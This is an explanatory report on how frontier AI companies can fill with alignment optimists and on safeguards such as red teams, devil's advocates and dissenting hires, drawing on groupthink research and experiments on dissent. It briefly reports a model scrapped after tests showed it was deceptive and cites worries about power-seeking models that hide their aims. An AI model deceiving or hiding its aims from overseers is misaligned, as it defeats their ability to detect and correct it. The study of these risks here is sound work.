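# Institutional safeguards against uniform optimism inside frontier AI companies

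## The problem and the safeguards proposed

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. All three employ people to work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Nobody yet knows whether that can be done in time. People who think it probably can are more likely to join these companies and stay than people who think it probably can't. So a company could fill up with optimists without anyone planning it, and they would then decide what to train and when to release it.

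Proposals for restoring disagreement inside frontier AI companies include creating teams to attack the company's own safety work and deliberately hiring people who expect that work to fail. The case for having such safeguards is much clearer than whether they change decisions or survive once they cost money.

### Why informed people disagree about alignment

Developers train a model by reinforcing outputs that score well, rather than programming its behaviour line by line, and then examine the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the evidence, describes two ways this goes wrong. The goal that developers reward may be a poor stand-in for the one they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. The model may also learn the wrong lesson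 from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. The review describes alignment in general as a scientific problem that is still open.

Optimists point out that things have gone better than many people feared. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a news survey of the dispute from early 2026, gives two of the usual reasons for optimism. Models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they start with some grasp of human values, and progress has come in small steps, which lets developers fail, notice and try again. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of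 the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, agrees that current models are pretty well aligned but argues that they present only the easy version of the problem. People can read what today's models did and judge whether they misbehaved, and developers can use those judgements as ground truth to correct them. Developers can no longer do this once a system does things too complex for its overseers to follow. Two years earlier, Hubinger had given a 5–10% chance that training on text alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model, and when that didn't happen, he cut his estimate to 1–5%. He had given 20–25% to a different route, in which developers train models to pursue long-term goals in the world, such as running a business, and so select for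 models that seek power and hide their aims. This remained his greatest worry, because developers had done too little such training for the evidence to bear on it.

Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, thanks Leike for comments on the document. Leike told Transformer that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode". Both work at Anthropic, draw on the same literature, and agree about much of what present models do. They differ on how far success with those models carries over to much stronger ones, which is hard to settle before the stronger ones exist.

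Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover within a year is nearer 10% than 1%. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee but was speaking as a private citizen. Christiano thinks the companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now, but he conceded that few people agree.

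New evidence doesn't necessarily bring optimists and pessimists closer together. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. An optimist can fairly say that the tests worked, and a pessimist that a leading developer's methods had just produced a deceptive model and a cleverer one might have passed.

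Some of the wider disagreement arises because people have read different things. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Views also varied by occupation. On a five-point scale, agreement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI averaged 1.29 among safety researchers and 2.93 among academics. The sample is weak, because only about one in ten of those invited replied and most of the handful of safety researchers came through a single fellowship.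 The survey also can't show whether people's jobs shape their beliefs or whether they choose jobs that fit beliefs they already hold.

### How a company comes to agree with itself

Optimism homogeneity means that nearly everyone who shapes an organisation's decisions is hopeful about the same uncertain question, in this case whether alignment can be solved in time. A company with many worried junior staff could still have optimism homogeneity if those staff do not shape its decisions. An alignment pessimist is someone who thinks current methods will probably fail to align AI much more capable than people.

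Four things could produce it, and they call for different remedies.

The first two are who joins and who leaves. In the 1980s, the psychologist Benjamin Schneider built a general theory of organisations on them, called the attraction-selection-attrition model. According to the model, people are drawn to organisations whose members resemble them, organisations pick applicants who fit, and those who don't fit leave. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarises the result as an evolution towards psychological sameness.

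A worked example with invented figures shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people could plausibly work at a company, half of them optimists about alignment and half pessimists. If 40% of the optimists and 10% of the pessimists join, the company gets 200 optimists and 50 pessimists, so 80% of the joiners are optimists. If 10% of the optimists and 25% of the pessimists then leave each year, about 146 optimists and 21 pessimists remain after three years, and the cohort is 87% optimist. After ten years it is 96% optimist, which matters if the company draws its leaders from its longest-serving employees.

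The company as a whole keeps hiring, so it settles somewhere less extreme. Hold headcount constant, keep the same mix of joiners, and call the number of hires each year *H*. Each group stops growing or shrinking when its arrivals equal its departures:

- optimists: 0.80*H* ÷ 0.10 = 8*H*
- pessimists: 0.20*H* ÷ 0.25 = 0.8*H*

Pessimists end up as 0.8 parts in 8.8, or about 9% of staff. This happens without anyone changing their mind or arguing, and the calculation uses no evidence about alignment.

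The same result comes from multiplying odds. Candidates start at one to one, optimists are four times as likely to join, and pessimists are two and a half times as likely to leave, so the company ends up with ten optimists for every pessimist, or about 91% optimists. Equalising recruitment rates alone would lower that long-run share to 71%, and equalising departure rates alone would lower it to 80%. Fast growth reduces the effect of unequal departures because most staff have joined recently, so a company that doubled every year would be about 82% optimists.

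If optimists outnumbered pessimists ten to one on a large staff, a committee of six drawn at random would have no pessimists 56% of the time, compared with less than 2% of the time if it were drawn from the original candidates.

Real filters may be much weaker than these. In the experiment reported in *Do People Make the Place?*, subjects received job offers from two organisations and accepted one. Subjects who chose different organisations differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured, which is only weak support for Schneider's model. The model also concerns personality and values, and a belief about a technical question might sort people more or less strongly than those do. A belief that the employer's main product could be catastrophic seems likely to sort them more strongly, but that is a guess.

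The third cause is pressure to conform. Pessimists stay at the company but keep quiet or drift towards the prevailing view. The best-known account of how this happens is Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, which holds that cohesive groups seeking agreement stop appraising alternatives realistically. The surrounding culture may add to the pressure. Zershaaneh Qureshi, writing up an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes "doomer" as Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, but notes that technical safety work seems better insulated from the stigma.

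Pay is the fourth. Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, asked why companies give options to middle managers who can barely move the share price. The grants made sense as a way to attract people who were optimistic about the firm, but were too small to motivate harder work. By their calculation, a somewhat risk-averse employee who expected the shares to rise about 25% a year would prefer salary plus options to a cash package costing the employer the same.

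A person can easily be optimistic about a company's share price without being optimistic about alignment. The two overlap, though, because someone who expects a disaster, or a long halt for safety, should put a lower value on equity that pays out only if neither happens. Owning the equity might also make a hopeful reading of the evidence more comfortable, though Oyer and Schaefer's data don't test this. They also found that options appear to help companies keep staff, since leaving means giving something up. This would work against uniform optimism by keeping pessimists as well as optimists, though it might not make the pessimists any more likely to speak up.

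In principle, each possible cause of uniform optimism can be identified by different evidence. If optimists are more likely to join, new recruits will already be disproportionately optimistic. If pessimists are more likely to leave, long-serving staff will be more optimistic than recent hires, and exit interviews should show why the others left. If people are conforming, their anonymous answers will be gloomier than what they say in meetings. If pay is the cause, optimism will rise with the size of an employee's shareholding. The cause affects which safeguard will work. Hiring pessimists, for example, won't help if employees keep their doubts to themselves, because the new hires will stay silent too.

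### Why it matters even if the optimists are right

A company of optimists could be right that alignment is solvable and still be wrong about a particular model, test or release, which are the things it actually decides on. People who share an assumption tend to miss the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that three reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw. If they miss things for unrelated reasons, all three will overlook it 2.7% of the time. That rises to 30% if they miss it for the same reason, because they all trust the method that produced it, and the second and third reviewers then add nothing.

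Agreement among staff also stops being informative. In the example above, 91% of staff end up sharing a view because of who was hired, so a board member or regulator would be wrong to treat it as the verdict of the people closest to the evidence. The staff could make the same error about themselves. All of this applies equally to an organisation of pessimists, which would have its own unexamined mistakes.

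The research that Jackson and Chung review links workforce diversity to better strategic decisions and more innovation, but also to more conflict, less cohesion and higher turnover. Most of it measures characteristics such as age, sex and education, so it is indirect evidence about differences of belief. Still, the turnover finding is a problem for anyone hoping to reduce homogeneity through recruitment, because departures partly caused that homogeneity.

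### Five safeguards and four tests

The proposals fall into five groups.

- Internal stress-testing and red teams. Stress-testing is work meant to show how an organisation's own safety methods or safety claims could fail, and a red team is a group assigned to attack a plan, system or claim in order to find its weaknesses.
- Designated dissenters. The usual form is the devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against a proposal whatever that person believes. Authentic dissent, by contrast, comes from someone who holds the view.
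- Pre-mortems. A team assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. The exercise is a close relative of structured analytic techniques, the step-by-step procedures that intelligence analysts follow to reduce bias.
- Outside advisory bodies. Independent directors, expert advisers and external evaluators look at the company's decisions without depending on it for a career.
- Hiring people who disagree. The company recruits alignment pessimists and tries to keep them, ideally in posts where their judgement counts.

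A company can formally adopt any of these safeguards and see no effect. Four tests help show whether a safeguard is working, and they apply to every safeguard discussed below.

1. Does it yield independent dissent? The objections have to come from people who are free to reach an unwelcome conclusion and able to think of one. A red team hired through the same filters as everyone else may be neither.
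2. Does the dissent get to the decision-makers? A finding that stops at a middle manager, or reaches the board as one softened line in a summary, fails here.
3. Can it change the decision? In a frontier AI company that means whether to train or release a model, or what goes into two documents. One is the safety framework, the published rules tying safeguards to the capabilities of the company's models. The other is the risk report, the written case that the danger from those models is acceptably low. A challenge procedure that cannot change a decision but makes it look well examined is dissent theatre, and it may be worse than no procedure, since it lends the decision a credibility that nothing has earned.
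4. Does it last when it becomes costly? Keeping a stress-testing team is cheap in a year when its findings delay nothing. It gets expensive when the team wants to hold back a model that a competitor is about to match, and a company can then overrule the team, starve it of staff and computing power, or reorganise it out of existence.

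## Groupthink theory and its rivals

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, introduced the theory of groupthink in 1971 to explain how groups of able people had made disastrous decisions. He studied four American failures: the lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam. He compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up to the failures.

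### Janis's model

In the groupthink model, certain conditions make a group seek agreement, which produces eight symptoms. These lead the group to decide badly, and the decision then probably fails. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sorts the starting conditions into three categories.

- Cohesion. Members are strongly attached to the group. Janis thought groupthink couldn't happen without this, but that it wasn't enough by itself.
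- Structural faults. The group is insulated from outsiders, its leader pushes a favoured option, it has no methodical procedure for deciding, and its members share a background and an ideology.
- Stress. Members face an outside threat and see little hope of a better plan than the leader's, or recent failures and moral dilemmas have lowered their self-esteem.

Optimism homogeneity would count as a shared ideology, which Janis added to the list after studying Watergate.

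*Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) lists the eight symptoms of groupthink under Janis's three categories. Members overestimate the group, feeling invulnerable and taking its morality for granted. They become closed-minded, explaining away warnings and stereotyping opponents. Finally, they push for uniformity. Members censor their own doubts, mistake silence for agreement and pressure anyone who objects, while self-appointed "mindguards" keep unwelcome information from the rest.

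A group in this state considers too few objectives and options. It doesn't examine the risks of its preferred option or reconsider those it has rejected. It searches poorly for information, reads what it finds selectively and makes no contingency plan.

Janis proposed nine remedies. Leaders should ask every member to criticise, and should keep their own preferences to themselves at first. Several groups under different leaders should work on the same question, and each should sometimes split into subgroups. Members should discuss the matter with trusted associates outside the group, outside experts should challenge the group's views, and someone should play devil's advocate at every meeting. A group facing a rival should spend extra time interpreting the rival's warning signals. After reaching agreement, the group should hold a "second-chance" meeting before going public. Much of what people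 now propose for AI companies is on this list. Forty years after Janis's first article, Rose was still urging researchers to test whether the remedies work.

### What the tests found

Researchers have tested groupthink theory by studying historical decisions and by running experiments. Esser (1998) reviewed both kinds of research in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues published the most rigorous historical study in 1992. Using accounts in history books, they scored ten decisions on a standard set of descriptions of group behaviour, then compared the results with the pattern a perfect example of groupthink would show. The results matched Janis's classification of all seven of his cases. Structural and procedural faults were strongly linked to agreement-seeking, but cohesion and stress were not.

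Clark McCauley's 1989 re-analysis shows why cohesion was such a poor predictor of groupthink. McCauley split the missile crisis into two decisions, giving eight decisions in all, six with groupthink and two without. All eight groups were cohesive and under threat, so neither condition could explain why only some went wrong. The best predictors were insulation, a leader who promoted an option, and homogeneity. Even these results are shaky. Aldag and Fuller counted how often the six conditions that did vary were present, and found them in 21 of 36 possible instances for the groupthink decisions and 5 of 12 for the others. Without Watergate, the first figure falls to 15 of 30.

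Another weakness of historical studies is hindsight. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who learn of a bad outcome infer a bad process. Most of the case studies also examined only failures, and it's hard to say what causes failure without looking at successes. Esser does report some support for the last step in Janis's theory, from defective decision-making to bad outcomes. In a study of 19 international crises, American interests fared worse when the decision process had more of the defects Janis described.

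In a typical experiment, small groups of students spend 20 to 40 minutes on an invented problem. Esser found 11 laboratory studies, which gave little or no support to the idea that cohesion leads to groupthink. To vary cohesion, some researchers compared friends with strangers, and others told group members that they were compatible. Two of the studies found that cohesion had no effect. Carrie Leana's found that members of cohesive groups censored themselves less, the opposite of what Janis predicted. A pooled analysis of nine experiments found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though there were hints that cohesion based on personal liking made decisions worse in large groups.

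Experiments gave more support to the theory's claim about directive leadership. Matie Flowers trained some leaders to press for their own solution and others to invite discussion. Groups whose leaders pressed for their own solution suggested fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Leana got a similar result with 52 groups. Her groups tended to go along with a directive leader's choice, even though members privately agreed with it less. If a company's staff went along with an optimistic leader despite private doubts, the company would look much more optimistic than its staff were.

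Aldag and Fuller object that part of this result is true by definition, since a group whose leader doesn't allow open exploration of options will explore fewer of them. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, note that few experiments have produced the bad decisions that are supposed to be groupthink's hallmark.

In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues gave some groups a shared label and told some that trainers would show a video of their discussion to classes if they performed poorly. Groups with both the label and the threat made poor decisions. Threatened groups decided better when the experimenters gave them an excuse for possible failure, which suggests that the members had been protecting the group's image. But according to Esser, groups with neither the label nor the threat also decided badly, which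 is hard to reconcile with any simple version of groupthink theory.

Turner and Pratkanis distinguish three readings of Janis: groupthink requires all of his conditions, it grows stronger as more of them are present, or it depends on the particular conditions in each situation. They found no published evidence for the first two. The third fits the evidence better but predicts very little. They also warned that textbooks were reporting the theory as fact and that people were accepting it out of conformity.

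Later work has also challenged Janis's model. Robert Baron argued in 2005 that the symptoms of groupthink are common in groups that lack Janis's conditions, and Rose cites Baron to argue that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of settings than Janis envisaged. If so, finding the symptoms in a company is weak evidence of what caused them. In 2000 Won-Woo Park ran the most complete test of the model, with 64 teams of four students. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, reports that 2 of Park's 23 predictions held up and that 7 had significant results in the opposite direction. Aldag concludes that nothing since the 1990s has rescued the model.

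Aldag and Fuller's replacement, the general group problem-solving model, drops the assumption that agreement is harmful. For example, "too few alternatives" becomes "number of alternatives", so that researchers can ask whether more would have helped. The model also allows for political motives, since members may go along with a leader to get something they want, such as promotion or an ally, rather than because the group has clouded their judgement. It is closer to a list of variables to measure than a theory, and it makes few predictions of its own.

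Later research supports only a fairly modest part of Janis's theory. Leaders who announce a preference narrow the discussion, and some evidence suggests that methodical procedures widen it. People do suppress doubts to fit in, but psychologists knew that before Janis. The evidence does not support his claim that close-knit groups are more prone to groupthink, so an AI company has no good reason to make its teams less friendly.

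### Denial without pressure to conform

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou showed how colleagues could ignore bad news together even if nobody pressed them to agree. His model assumes that everyone sees the same news and so has nothing to learn from watching the others. People in the model feel hope and dread about the future, and they have some choice about whether to dwell on a warning or explain it away.

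Each member of a group either presses ahead with a joint project (effort = 1), at some personal cost, or holds back (effort = 0). The member's final payoff is:

payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

Here θ is the value of the project, which is high if the news is good and low if it is bad. A fraction α of the outcome depends on the member's own choice, and the remaining 1 − α depends on colleagues. While waiting for the outcome, the member also feels hope or dread equal to a fraction *s* of the payoff they expect.

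Bénabou uses the term "Mutually Assured Delusion" for the way denial spreads when bad news means that pressing ahead does harm (θ below zero). The more colleagues ignore the news and press ahead, the worse the future looks to anyone who faces the facts, and the more tempting it is to ignore them. If pressing ahead still does some good despite the news (θ above zero), colleagues who do so make the truth easier to face.

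Some invented figures show the switch. Let a good project be worth 10 and a bad one −10, and let nine projects in ten be good. Set α at 0.2 and *s* at 0.25, let pressing ahead cost 1, and ignore discounting and any effort that self-deception takes. After bad news, a member's total is:

| | Colleagues accept the news | Colleagues ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Member accepts the news | 0 | −10 |
| Member ignores it | −0.5 | −9 |

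If colleagues accept the news, the project stops, and a member who accepts it too has nothing to dread. Denial would give that member 2.5 units of hope but take 1 unit of effort and cause 2 units of self-inflicted losses, so accepting the news is better. If colleagues carry on regardless, a realist loses 8 units because of them and another 2 from dreading that loss. A denier wastes the 1 unit of effort and loses the full 10, but gains 2 units of hope in the meantime. The net loss is 9, so denial is now the better choice. The hope is smaller than in the first case because someone who habitually ignores bad news can't fully trust good news.

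Each pattern sustains itself, so two companies with the same technology, evidence and kind of staff could end up with opposite cultures, and everyone in the company that ignores the news would be worse off.

The model also gives leaders a larger role than Janis did. People are affected most by how those with the most power over their future handle bad news. Managers' mistakes usually hurt staff more than staff's mistakes hurt managers, so both realism and denial tend to spread from managers to staff.

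In the model, the prospect of catastrophe can make people either more or less realistic. A worse outcome makes one's own mistakes more harmful, which favours realism, but it also makes the truth more frightening if colleagues are pressing ahead. When members' fates are closely tied, this fear can outweigh the incentive for realism, and worse news can push a realistic group into denial.

In Bénabou's account, members of a group prone to harmful denial would all want protection for whistle-blowers or a standing devil's advocate before any bad news arrives, because denial is less attractive when somebody will bring the facts up again anyway. After bad news has arrived and they have committed themselves, the same people may all want to silence whoever reports it. If this is right, a company should create its safeguards early and make them hard to remove.

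The evidence is suggestive at best. In two sets of experiments, people who were told how they ranked on IQ adjusted their beliefs less after bad news than after good news. Bénabou cited a study of the American housing bubble, which found that managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They put their own money at risk, so they probably believed in what they were selling. But people who were already hopeful about housing may have chosen to work in mortgages. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of denial across a whole firm.

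The model predicts groupthink in ventures that use new and complex technology and are generally profitable but carry a small chance of disaster, especially where people have few ways out. Frontier AI companies fit most of this description. Their researchers can change employers, but someone who expects a global catastrophe can't escape it by resigning. The model is harder to apply to AI because outsiders would suffer the same catastrophe, so dread alone should make them deny it just as readily. If denial makes employees more hopeful than the public, it must be because of what they in particular stand to lose, such as equity, reputation or years of specialised work.

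### Does groupthink explain AI companies?

Douglas Yeung, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, argued in the *San Francisco Chronicle* that OpenAI's desire for employees "perfectly aligned" with its mission meant a lot of groupthink in practice (*AI companies say safety is a priority. It's not*, 2024). Yeung proposed that AI companies give up non-disparagement clauses, reward employees who find flaws, and place devil's advocates in their software and policy teams.

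The examples in the piece fit groupthink poorly. Nine current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter accusing the company of stifling dissent. A Microsoft engineer asked the company to withdraw an image tool and posted publicly about it when it didn't. By the engineer's account, Microsoft's lawyers then demanded that the post be deleted. Frances Haugen released Facebook's internal research on harm to teenage girls. These people noticed a problem and spoke up, whereas groupthink would lead one to expect silence or a sincere belief that nothing was wrong.

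The cases show pressure on dissenters, but that is only one of the eight symptoms of groupthink. Janis required nearly all of them, along with the conditions that produce groupthink and the defective decisions that follow, before diagnosing it. Much of the pressure was also legal. The NZ Herald reported the group's claim that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign restrictive non-disparagement agreements. Someone who stays quiet because of a contract isn't conforming in Janis's sense, and a devil's advocate wouldn't help. OpenAI has said it took steps to end such terms.

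Scale is another problem, because Janis was describing small groups making urgent decisions under severe stress. Aldag says it is inappropriate to invoke the theory in other settings. A hopeful view of alignment that thousands of employees hold over several years does not fit those conditions. A few executives deciding overnight whether to match a rival's release would fit them much better.

A variant of groupthink theory by the political scientist Paul 't Hart may suit AI companies better. He distinguished groupthink driven by fear of failure from collective overoptimism, in which members see a chance of a great success and stop attending to the risks. According to Esser's review, 't Hart and colleagues argued that holding members accountable for a decision should help groups that fear failure but not overoptimistic ones. Esser presents this as an argument, not an experimental result. If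 they are right, holding executives personally accountable for a release might do little when they see it mainly as an opportunity.

People can still use "groupthink" loosely to mean too much deference to agreement. Aldag doesn't object to this, as long as examples of it aren't treated as support for Janis's whole model. But the loose sense doesn't explain why people agree.

### Four explanations and their remedies

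Conformity is the only part of groupthink theory that has been tested and not refuted. The rival explanations are selection, incentives and competition, and competition could produce the same decisions even if nobody were optimistic.

| Explanation | What it predicts inside a company | Remedy that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Staff have doubts they don't voice, and stated opinions move when the leader's do | Leaders speak last, anonymous channels, protection for dissenters |
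| Selection | Staff say what they think, and most of them are sincerely hopeful from their first day | Recruit and keep people who disagree, and consult outsiders |
| Incentives | Hope rises with personal stakes, and people avoid work that might turn up bad news | Reviewers whose pay and careers don't depend on the product, and protections set up in advance |
| Competition | Staff and leaders admit the risks, and the company goes ahead anyway | Rules or agreements that bind rivals too |

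In McCauley's re-analysis of six groupthink decisions, members of the groups that approved the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam conformed in public without being persuaded. In the other four cases, members came to believe what the group believed. An anonymous survey would not detect this second kind of conformity, because members would express the group's view in private as well.

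OpenAI's history gives some support to selection as an explanation. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, that nearly half the staff who worked on long-term risks had left within several months. Kokotajlo was a critic who had also left, and his figure doesn't show what the remaining staff believed. Still, a company that loses people that fast from the group most likely to object will reach agreement more easily. Its managers may not see this as a problem. Bénabou cites work by Eric Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it, which makes those employees easier to motivate and coordinate. Hiring people who disagree would mean giving up some of that benefit.

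The most direct evidence on incentives would come from a change in what employees stand to lose. If a company let its staff sell most of their shares, optimism that rested on those shares should weaken over the following months, while optimism that came from hiring should not change. A change of leader would similarly test conformity. If employees' opinions shifted with the new leader's, that would point to conformity or to Bénabou's downward spread of denial. Otherwise, the result would point to selection in hiring.

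Competition is easiest to see in the timing of decisions. Axios' *Open letters can't slow AI's juggernaut* (2024) reported that Google had moved more cautiously until OpenAI's success convinced its leaders and investors that they had no choice but to speed up. Hiring can't plausibly have changed the outlook of such a large company that quickly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. When companies with different leaders and cultures move the same way, the cause is probably something they share.

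According to the newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". This doesn't sound like groupthink, since Kaplan was describing a constraint, not denying a danger. But a company that mainly wanted the revenue could give the same reason, so his statement doesn't prove the competition explanation either.

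The explanations can also work together. Competition may set the pace, and selection may leave few people to object to it. But competition limits what any internal safeguard can do. A red team might convince every executive that a model is dangerous, and the executives might still release it because they expect a less careful rival to release something similar within weeks.

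## Experiments on assigned and authentic dissent

Competition can override a warning only after someone gives it. Janis wanted a devil's advocate at every meeting to make sure someone raised objections, and researchers have since run dozens of studies on whether assigned objections work as well as sincere ones. Sincere dissenters usually do better. Having a devil's advocate often works better than having no one object, but not in every experiment, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers measured.

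### The same arguments, sincere or assigned

In 2001, Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published two experiments that kept the arguments identical and varied only whether the dissenter believed them. Nemeth describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal-injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands, of which the lowest was $1 to $75,000 and the highest was more than $525,000. The researchers had picked a case that leads people to favour a low award, and every participant started below $150,000.

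Every message that participants saw came from a program. Two of the three simulated group members always agreed with the participant. The third, person B, also agreed in some groups. In others, B argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted how many thoughts were the participants' own rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and noted which side each one favoured.

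People who faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and gave balanced attention to both sides. The devil's advocate was supposed to make people question their existing view, but those who faced one came up with more thoughts in favour of it, which psychologists call bolstering.

An obvious fix is to appoint an advocate who believes the objections. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. One member of each group was the experimenters' accomplice and typed from a script. In one condition, the accomplice acted as a sincere dissenter. In the other three, the experimenter asked the accomplice to play devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know the accomplice's real opinion, knew that the accomplice sided with the majority, or knew that the accomplice believed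 the objections. Afterwards, participants wrote down as many solutions as they could.

Only the sincere dissenter led people to think of more solutions, and more creative ones. Neither the devil's advocate's real opinion nor the group's knowledge of it made a difference on any measure. Even when everyone knew that the advocate believed the objections, the experimenter's request to voice them removed the benefit. Nemeth suggests that role-play shows no courage, and that people don't engage with a role-player because they can't persuade one. If so, an AI company that made its best-known alignment pessimist the official critic might weaken objections that the same person would have raised anyway.

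Neither experiment measured whether anyone reached a better decision. There was no correct award in the injury case, and a longer list of solutions helps a group only if it then picks a good one. Identical scripts also leave out what may be the main advantage of a devil's advocate. In a real meeting, someone whose job is to find faults may raise an objection nobody else would have thought of.

### Groups that start out disagreeing

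To measure the quality of decisions, researchers need a problem with a right answer that groups tend to miss. Garold Stasser and William Titus devised one in 1985, now called a hidden profile. Each member of the group holds part of the evidence, and what each of them can see points to the wrong option. Suppose that three people are choosing between two job candidates:

| | What each member knows | What the three know between them |
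|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 2 strengths, 1 weakness | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| Candidate B | 1 strength, 1 weakness | 3 strengths, 1 weakness |

Suppose three group members must choose between options A and B. All three know the same two strengths of A and the same weakness of B, but each knows a different weakness of A and a different strength of B. Each member alone would choose A, so a vote would be unanimous. They can only find out that B is better by sharing what each of them alone knows. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the researchers divided it among the members.

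Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, used this design to test whether disagreement helps. They analysed 135 groups of three students, who acted as an airline committee choosing one of four candidates for a long-distance pilot job. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student studied only six of the ten facts about each candidate, which showed three strengths and three weaknesses for the best candidate and four strengths and two weaknesses for each of the others. In earlier trials, 87% of students who saw all the facts chose the best candidate, compared with 11% of those who saw only one member's share.

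The students first stated their preferences alone. The experimenters then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed, and told each group that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member knew something the others didn't. Each group had to reach a unanimous decision.

| Group | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |
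| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |

The groups that agreed on a wrong candidate most closely resemble a uniformly optimistic company. They talked for 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54% of the facts, compared with 26 minutes and 71% for groups that disagreed. One group that agreed mentioned no facts. Its members compared preferences, saw that they matched and chose the candidate they all preferred. Groups that disagreed also spent less of their time repeating facts that everyone knew or that suited the speaker.

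Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that someone who challenges a majority frees other people to think, even if the challenger is wrong. The rise from 7% to 26% in the share of groups that solved the problem supports this, but not strongly. Only two of the 28 uniform groups solved it, and if one more had, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

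The benefit of having one member who preferred the right candidate is much clearer. Groups with one such member chose the right candidate 62% of the time, even though that member couldn't prove the case from the facts they had. Picking one member's preference at random would have given the right choice 33% of the time. The experimenters couldn't assign anyone to prefer the right candidate, though, so the students who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

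Earlier experiments gave less support to the idea that disagreement helps when everyone is wrong. Stasser and Titus tried to create groups with two opposing camps, both wrong, and 12% of these found the best option, compared with 24% of groups meant to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues blame the method, because at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended preferences. In a 2002 study by Brodbeck and others, the success rate was 0% for groups that agreed, 5% for groups with one dissenter and 50% for groups whose three members all disagreed. However, there were only three options, so one member of each group in which everyone disagreed had to be right.

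An alignment pessimist who is wrong about the long run might still make colleagues examine a particular release more carefully, but the evidence for this comes mainly from a modest difference in one experiment. There is better evidence that a group benefits from having a member who is right about the decision it is making.

### Real disagreement and devil's advocates together

A few experiments have combined real disagreement with devil's advocates. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option, and in others they split two to one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how far the groups looked for information that supported the option they already favoured.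 Real disagreement was better than a devil's advocate at preventing this one-sided search, partly because it affected how confident the groups were.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied escalation, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or even invest more in it. Participants first decided individually how to divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then put them in groups of three that either shared a preference or disagreed, and asked one member of some groups to play devil's advocate while the group made a series of decisions. Escalation fell in groups that had both a real difference of opinion and a devil's advocate.

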